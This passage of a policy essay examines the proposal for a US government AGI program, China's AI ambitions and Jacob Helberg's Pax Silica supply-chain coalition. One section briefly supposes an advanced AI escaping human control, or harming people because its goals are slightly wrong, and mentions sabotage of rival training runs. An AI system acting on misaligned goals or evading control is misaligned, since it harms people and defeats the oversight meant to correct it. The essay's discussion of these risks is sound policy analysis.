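The Commission also received classified briefings, so it may have had evidence that it could not publish. But Kuiken's account suggests that the proposal did not depend on such evidence. He told his colleagues to "assume" that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This argument for precaution could hold even if China was not racing. Helberg told Reuters as fact that China was racing, though he could have defended the claim more easily if he had presented it as a risk.

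Lovely also criticized the inconsistent definition and several technical errors, all of which appear in the chapter. The Commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, called the company OpenAI "a closed model", and wrote that generative models "transmit algorithms into text". It seems that nobody with technical knowledge checked the draft carefully. This is a bad sign in a report whose main recommendation is about AI, but it is weak evidence about China's intentions.

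Lovely compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. The Soviet Union turned out to have four, while the United States had dozens. The comparison is fair in that evidence for the claim was missing, and Lovely was careful not to claim that China was *not* racing. But it fits Chinese capabilities less well, because two months after the report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model close to the best American ones.

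Later evidence has made parts of Helberg's claim more plausible. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Pentagon had told Congress that Chinese developers narrowed the gap in language models during 2024, and Luong finds that the gap narrowed dramatically in 2025. Some Chinese companies openly want AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described it as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors in February 2025 that it was his company's main objective. Alibaba also promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years.

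Chinese government policy is harder to interpret, partly because a key term is difficult to translate. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators often render as "artificial general intelligence". Luong argues that in Chinese documents the phrase means broadly capable AI, without the comparison to human intelligence, and translates it as "general AI". She points to the government's "AI+" initiative of August 2025, which organized Chinese AI policy around widespread adoption. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, was blunter in his testimony to a House committee: "The goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI" (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*).

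The spending figures fit that view. China's major cloud companies invested less than $40 billion in 2025 by the estimate Luong prefers, though she notes that Bank of America put the Chinese total as high as $98 billion. The American company xAI used about 33 times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. But US export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, and the House Select Committee on the CCP blames China's lagging models on its weak chip manufacturing. If China wanted AGI but couldn't get enough chips, its spending might look much the same. Luong leaves open whether China chose its strategy or adopted it out of necessity.

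Helberg's sentence is therefore true of several Chinese companies. Public evidence shows that the Chinese state is determined to spread AI through the economy and reduce dependence on foreign technology, but it does not show a crash program for AGI. The distinction matters because the Commission proposed a state program and justified it by the threat of a rival state.

Luong's paper also gives a reason to doubt that an AGI project would be enough. She describes a cycle in which cheap, open Chinese models spread through factories and robots, which generate data that improve the models. American export controls mainly target the chips used to train frontier models, and an AGI project would also focus on frontier models. If she is right, the United States could build the best model and still fall behind in using AI, unless AGI proves as decisive as Kuiken expects.

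### Sabotage, safety and control

The best-known strategic objection is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a rival would have reason to stop an American project to build AI far beyond human ability, because the United States could dominate the rival if the project succeeded, and the system could endanger everyone if the Americans lost control of it.

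A rival would also have the means to interfere. Large data centers are hard to hide, and a rival could steal from them, corrupt training runs through cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They want the United States to keep competing, but they favor chip security, domestic manufacturing and deterrence over an open bid for a monopoly.

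Supporters of a national project can reply that any AGI project would invite sabotage, whoever paid for it, and that a government would protect it better than a company. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that private laboratories could not keep their models from Chinese spies, and that American developers could slow down for safety when it mattered most only if they had a comfortable lead.

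The reply about security is good, since private data centers are already targets. The reply about safety depends on the project lengthening the lead. If Chan is right that Chinese leaders are not now aiming for AGI, a law committing the United States to "racing to and acquiring" it might change their minds, and Helberg's claim would become true because the United States had acted on it. Both countries would then have less time for testing.

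Others who want American leadership in AGI object only to using the Manhattan Project as the model. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) call it too narrow and prefer the Apollo program, which they see as a whole-of-society effort. Apollo was also public, so an American AGI project modeled on it would be easier for other countries to monitor, though perhaps no less alarming to them.

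The Commission proposed no measures for keeping AGI under control, such as safety tests, research on making such systems follow human intentions, or an official with the power to halt the work. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on someone being able to decide to slow down.

When Axios asked about the danger of humans losing control, Kuiken answered, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." His answer gave a reason to prefer American control of the technology, but did not address whether anyone could control it. He added that there were "definitely risks along the way" that the country would have to confront. Edmon Begoli, who founded an AI security center at Oak Ridge, a laboratory that grew out of the Manhattan Project, had described the risk to The Washington Times that April. He was less worried about a machine that wanted to kill people than about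 one "so good at doing what it does" that it hurt them because its goals were slightly wrong.

### What became of the recommendation

Congress has not created the program. The closest it came was a provision in the December 2025 defense policy law that required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee is supposed to study where the technology is going, how the department should govern it and what adversaries are doing. It should also examine the question about China that the Commission left unanswered, but it has no mandate to build anything.

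President Trump acted on the bottleneck Helberg had identified, but without starting a national AGI project. In July 2025 he signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centers and their power supplies. The order helps private developers whether or not they are trying to build AGI.

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission sounds more like the Commission's proposal, but its goal is scientific discovery, not AGI. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The department is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data on one platform, train AI models there and use them to speed up research in fields such as fusion and new materials. Private AI companies take part, as the Commission had wanted, but the order did not give AI suppliers a DX rating or provide multiyear funding, which only Congress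 can grant. Helberg, by then at the State Department, came to favor private companies over government-run projects.

The Commission also turned to other topics. Its 2025 report proposed a national quantum computing goal, "Quantum First" by 2030, and described how China's strengths in related industries reinforce one another. In March 2026 it published Luong's paper, which describes China's theory of AI leadership as resting on "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" rather than "a single breakthrough model". The paper's glossary still gives the 2024 definition of AGI, including both of its standards.

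## Helberg's policy at the State Department: Pax Silica, chip sales and access to AI models

On the Commission, Helberg could only advise Congress. President Trump then nominated him as under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment, a job in which he could negotiate with other governments. The Senate confirmed him in October 2025, and his title is now under secretary for economic affairs.

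Helberg listed his priorities in the *Statement of Jacob S. Helberg* (2025), his prepared testimony for a Senate hearing that June. He wanted to build a secure technology supply chain around "flagship projects", steer foreign investment into American factories, mines and energy, and open foreign markets to American companies. He repeated the historical argument he had made for the AGI program but did not mention AGI.

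Helberg's office has more influence than direct control. He can negotiate agreements, and his department helps review every export license for advanced chips, according to Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative*. But the Commerce Department issues the licenses, and Congress controls the money.

### The investments he planned to keep

In a May 2025 ethics disclosure, Helberg said he planned to keep investments in hundreds of companies, including OpenAI, SpaceX and Anduril, as Shaw (2025) reported in *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy*. Many holdings were tied to Founders Fund or to Khosla Ventures, where his husband, Keith Rabois, is a managing director. Helberg acknowledged a heightened risk of conflicts of interest. Shaw objected that these companies stood to gain from Helberg's work.

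Jeanne Shaheen, the senior Democrat on the committee, instead asked how Helberg could counter China if he had to stay out of meetings on space technology, renewable energy and AI, which his ethics agreement listed as areas of potential conflict (Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nominations*, 2025). Stricter recusal would leave Helberg less able to profit from his decisions, but also less able to do his job.

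Helberg did not address the holdings in his opening statement. He said that his experience as an investor had helped prepare him "to deploy American industry as a diplomatic instrument". Shaw wrote that the hearing included no substantial discussion of the conflicts.

Federal law bars officials from working on particular matters that would affect their own or a spouse's finances, unless they get a waiver, but it gives them more freedom to work on broad policy. Helberg could probably promote a coalition that helps the whole AI industry, but he might need a waiver to work on a contract that SpaceX wanted.

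### How Pax Silica works

On December 12, 2025, Helberg and representatives of Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom signed the Pax Silica declaration. It covers the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chip factories, data centers and shipping. The signatories aim to reduce "coercive dependencies" and protect sensitive technology, but the declaration is not binding.

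Pax Silica resembles the "techno-bloc" that Helberg proposed in his book, except that the bloc was to consist of democracies. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica in January 2026, and Kazakhstan joined later. Helberg told Jewish Insider that "shared supply chains are more important than shared ideologies", according to Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel*. This substantially changes the gray war thesis, which describes a struggle between democracies and autocracies. It may be good diplomacy, since the Gulf states have energy and capital, but Helberg can no longer define the American side by its form of government.

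In Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), the transcript of a public interview that January, Helberg divided the work into membership, policy and projects. The State Department chooses members that align with American priorities and can add to the supply chain. Singapore, for example, makes chips and runs some of the world's most advanced ports.

Helberg first wants members to agree on what counts as sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, so that the United States does not integrate its supply chain with an ally's and then learn that a foreign military owns the ally's biggest port. He also wants common measures against dumping. A country that dominates the refining of a mineral can flood the market whenever a competitor opens and drive it out of business with low prices. Members could respond with trade barriers or with gradually lowered caps on their dependence. Helberg said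 that members accepted the need for these conversations but that there was "still a long ways to go".

Projects start as pilots between two or more countries, and the plan is to extend the ones that work to the rest of the group.

India joined Pax Silica in early 2026, and ten more countries signed in one week in June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The EU joined the same week (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By July the coalition consisted of the United States, 22 other countries and the EU.

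Some of these governments have agreed to more than others. In June, 35 countries, including some outside Pax Silica, signed a statement on "AI opportunity". Helberg summarized its message as that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). In November, only ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to coordinate the protection of sensitive technologies and of infrastructure such as ports, energy and communications. The ten were the seven original signatories plus Qatar, the UAE and India. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden were expected to sign within days.

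### What has been announced and what has been paid for

In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to put $250 million of foreign aid into a Pax Silica Fund, alongside private and sovereign-wealth money. Public records do not show how much of the $250 million Congress has appropriated or the department has spent, according to *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) in Bureaucracy Times, a small outlet that links to the official announcements. Even if the department spends it all, its contribution will be one-thirtieth of the $7.5 billion that Congress had already given the Pentagon for supply-chain investments, according to Legis1.

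The most developed project is a cargo system in Panama. Companies would verify their shipments cryptographically, AI would assess the risk of each one, and customs officers would speed trusted cargo through. In June Helberg called it a $50 million aid package when he listed the coalition's "tangible projects" (IANS's *AI security*, 2026). The department did not invite applications for what appears to be the same project until August 12, and closed them eight days later. The official grants listing capped each award at $50 million but estimated total funding at $0. The department told applicants that the $50 million also covered possible expansion to other countries. Bureaucracy Times could not verify any award by November 17, though it cautioned that one might exist.

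Helberg's other examples in June were a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University and an industrial zone in the Philippines, which is still a proposal. At the launch he said the aim was to "pour concrete, smelt steel, and rack servers". So far Pax Silica is mainly a diplomatic achievement, though a year is not long for heavy industry, and a chip factory alone takes several years to build. The number of signatures is a poor measure of progress on supply chains.

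### Three races, and who should run them

Helberg argues that the United States has to win three races to win the AI race. In the innovation race, it must make the best technology. In the diffusion race, it must win market share, so that American systems become the world's default. In the supply-chain race, it must secure the minerals, factories and shipping that the other two races depend on, because a chip shortage would slow American developers no matter how good they were.

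He told Hudson that government-run projects would be too inefficient to win. "They're only going to be efficient if they're run by private companies," he said. He pointed out that SpaceX and other private companies now launch most satellites, a job NASA once did.

This is less of a reversal than it sounds from someone who had backed a Manhattan Project-like program a little over a year earlier. The Commission had also wanted private companies to do the work, under long government contracts, and Helberg was talking to Hudson about supply-chain projects, not AGI. The government's role has changed, though. The Commission wanted Congress to set the goal and pay for it, whereas Helberg's current plan is for governments to remove obstacles and offer incentives, with the private sector "in the driver's seat".

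His example fits the older plan better. SpaceX developed its cargo capsule and main rocket with the help of NASA contracts, so its success is stronger evidence for a government that buys from competing companies than for one that mostly stays out of the way. SpaceX was also one of the companies in which Helberg had planned to keep a stake.

### Selling chips to China

Days after launching Pax Silica, Helberg defended the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China, including the H200, which was still powerful but no longer Nvidia's best chip. He said winning required "the best innovation and the most diffusion". He acknowledged that spreading American technology creates more competition but thought the administration had "struck the right balance".

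He argued more fully at Hudson that exporting technology always gives up some of the lead, but that "exquisite technology that no one uses" doesn't win a race either. He compared AI to app stores, where customers want the one with the most apps. He added that the government still had the same security concerns and was looking for technical ways to keep advanced technology from reaching the wrong buyers.

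The argument is persuasive for a country like India. If Indian companies build on American chips and models, their software and skills will be tied to American suppliers, and Chinese suppliers will find it harder to win their business. The argument is less persuasive for China. Chinese developers might also stay tied to Nvidia, which would take sales from Chinese chipmakers, but they would use the chips to train models that compete with American ones. The sales would also give them more computing power, which is what they lack most, as the previous section described.

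In 2024 Helberg approved the Commission report that recommended tighter export controls, and he now defends looser ones. This is closer to a real reversal than his change on private companies. He could argue that he always wanted American technology to win and has only changed his mind about how to achieve that. His own view may also be unchanged, since an under secretary has to defend the president's policy in public. In Kyiv Post's account, he did not explain what was different from 2024.

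The administration has maintained this position. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

### Cutting off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In early June 2026, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the newest models from the American company Anthropic. The department cited national security without giving details, and Anthropic complied. Seth (2026) reports in *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* that access returned three weeks later. The White House was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to remove protections from its technology, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using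 it.

Helberg defended the order in July, telling Seth that it was meant to prevent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure in the United States and allied countries. He said the government had worked out a way to release the models without endangering infrastructure or the financial sector. The danger he described was plausible, because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. But the order sorted them crudely, by nationality, so it shut out a hospital's security team in Tokyo but not an American criminal.

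The defense also marks a change in Helberg's position. In 2024 he had said that existing laws governed AI well enough, and his associates were drafting an order to end safety reviews of next-generation models. By 2026 he was defending a government process that determined when a model was safe to release. He had accepted that a new model can be dangerous enough to justify delay, though his reason was narrower than that of most advocates of safety reviews, since he spoke of cyberattacks and not of losing control of AI.

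The timing was awkward for Pax Silica because Helberg was presenting the AI opportunity statement, with its message against restriction, in the same month that his government had shut allied users out of two leading models. A State Department representative told The National that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". That is true, but the order also exposed allies to the kind of dependency that Helberg had warned at Hudson opponents were using "as a leash", since it showed that countries that rely on American AI depend on decisions in Washington.

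### Choosing between two coalitions

In July 2026 Chinese President Xi Jinping launched a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the AI opportunity statement. In it the department warned that countries that also joined China's framework would be excluded from the American coalition (*US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026, a republished version of the Reuters story). Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both.

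In January Helberg had been more relaxed. He said in the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing* (2026) that if Europe wanted partnerships with other countries, "we are comfortable with that", as long as those countries would not coerce Europe. A journalist at Hudson asked whether mineral-rich countries with close ties to China, including Kazakhstan, were too "on the fence" to join Pax Silica. Helberg said "probably not", because "you have to meet people where they are" and minerals were less sensitive than chip manufacturing.

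These positions can be reconciled, since trading with China is different from joining its AI organization. But the United States wanted Kazakhstan for its minerals, and the letter threatened to expel it over a membership that has little to do with mining. The letter was only a draft, and Reuters did not report that Helberg wrote it.

China answered that forcing countries to choose sides serves no one (*US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race*, 2026). *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, quoted observers who called the demand a zero-sum maneuver that could split the world's AI supply chains. After the San Francisco Declaration, Science and Technology Daily, another official newspaper, accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" (*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation*, 2026).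 China may also attach conditions to its own offer, because Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to Chinese models.

Helberg answers this kind of criticism by saying that Pax Silica is a cooperative project that does not penalize outsiders. "It's actually not a China strategy, it's an America strategy," he told Hudson. But he had told the Senate that he shared the "top policy priority of winning our strategic competition with China", and sending the letter would make his answer hard to defend.

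### Tariffs, Taiwan and the Philippines

Lawmakers and diplomats have asked how the administration can build a coalition while imposing tariffs on its members. At the June 2025 hearing, Shaheen described a "senseless tariff brawl with our European allies". When Helberg testified to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in February 2026, Trump was also making territorial demands on Greenland and Canada. Legis1 cites a Politico report that European and Canadian diplomats considered the future of Pax Silica uncertain.

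Helberg thinks the tariffs help. He told Hudson that they were "probably our biggest source of leverage", because Americans are 5 percent of the world's consumers but account for 30 percent of its consumption. The tariffs did not keep out the EU, which joined four months after the House hearing. But leverage also makes the signatures harder to interpret, because a government that signs to protect its access to the American market may do as little as possible afterward. The framework does not bind it to do more.

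Analysts have questioned the coalition's membership. Trivium China, a research firm that Legis1 cites, noted that Taiwan had not signed, which left TSMC formally outside a coalition built around chips. Helberg told Hudson that the group had roughly 76 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity. He was probably counting Taiwan, which took part in the December summit, because the nine signatories at the time could hardly reach that total alone. Taiwan's missing signature may matter little if it cooperates anyway.

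Others doubt that Pax Silica will achieve more than earlier efforts. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* calls it novel but not the first attempt of its kind. Helberg answers that the older Minerals Security Partnership mainly brought together buyers of minerals, while Pax Silica includes the countries and companies that make things. The difference is real, but it will matter only if those companies change where they buy and build.

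The strongest public opposition is in the Philippines. The government there has agreed to an industrial hub in New Clark City, about two hours from Manila, that would cover roughly 3,000 football fields. It could use up to 90 million liters of water a day, enough for 450,000 people at 200 liters each. More than 70 organizations have formed a network against the project, and tens of thousands of people have protested. Opponents say it could strain water and power supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people, according to Maxwell's summary of a New York Times report.

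Critics also fear that the hub will erode Philippine sovereignty, a concern that resembles Helberg's own warning about foreign control of the back end. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. defended the hub in his July State of the Nation address, promising "quality jobs". Helberg responded to the sovereignty concern in an interview with Seth (2026), *Philippines, sovereignty, Pax Silica Industrial Hub*, by giving the Philippines a commitment on the project. The terms of the final agreement matter more than an official's assurance, especially on whose law applies inside the zone.
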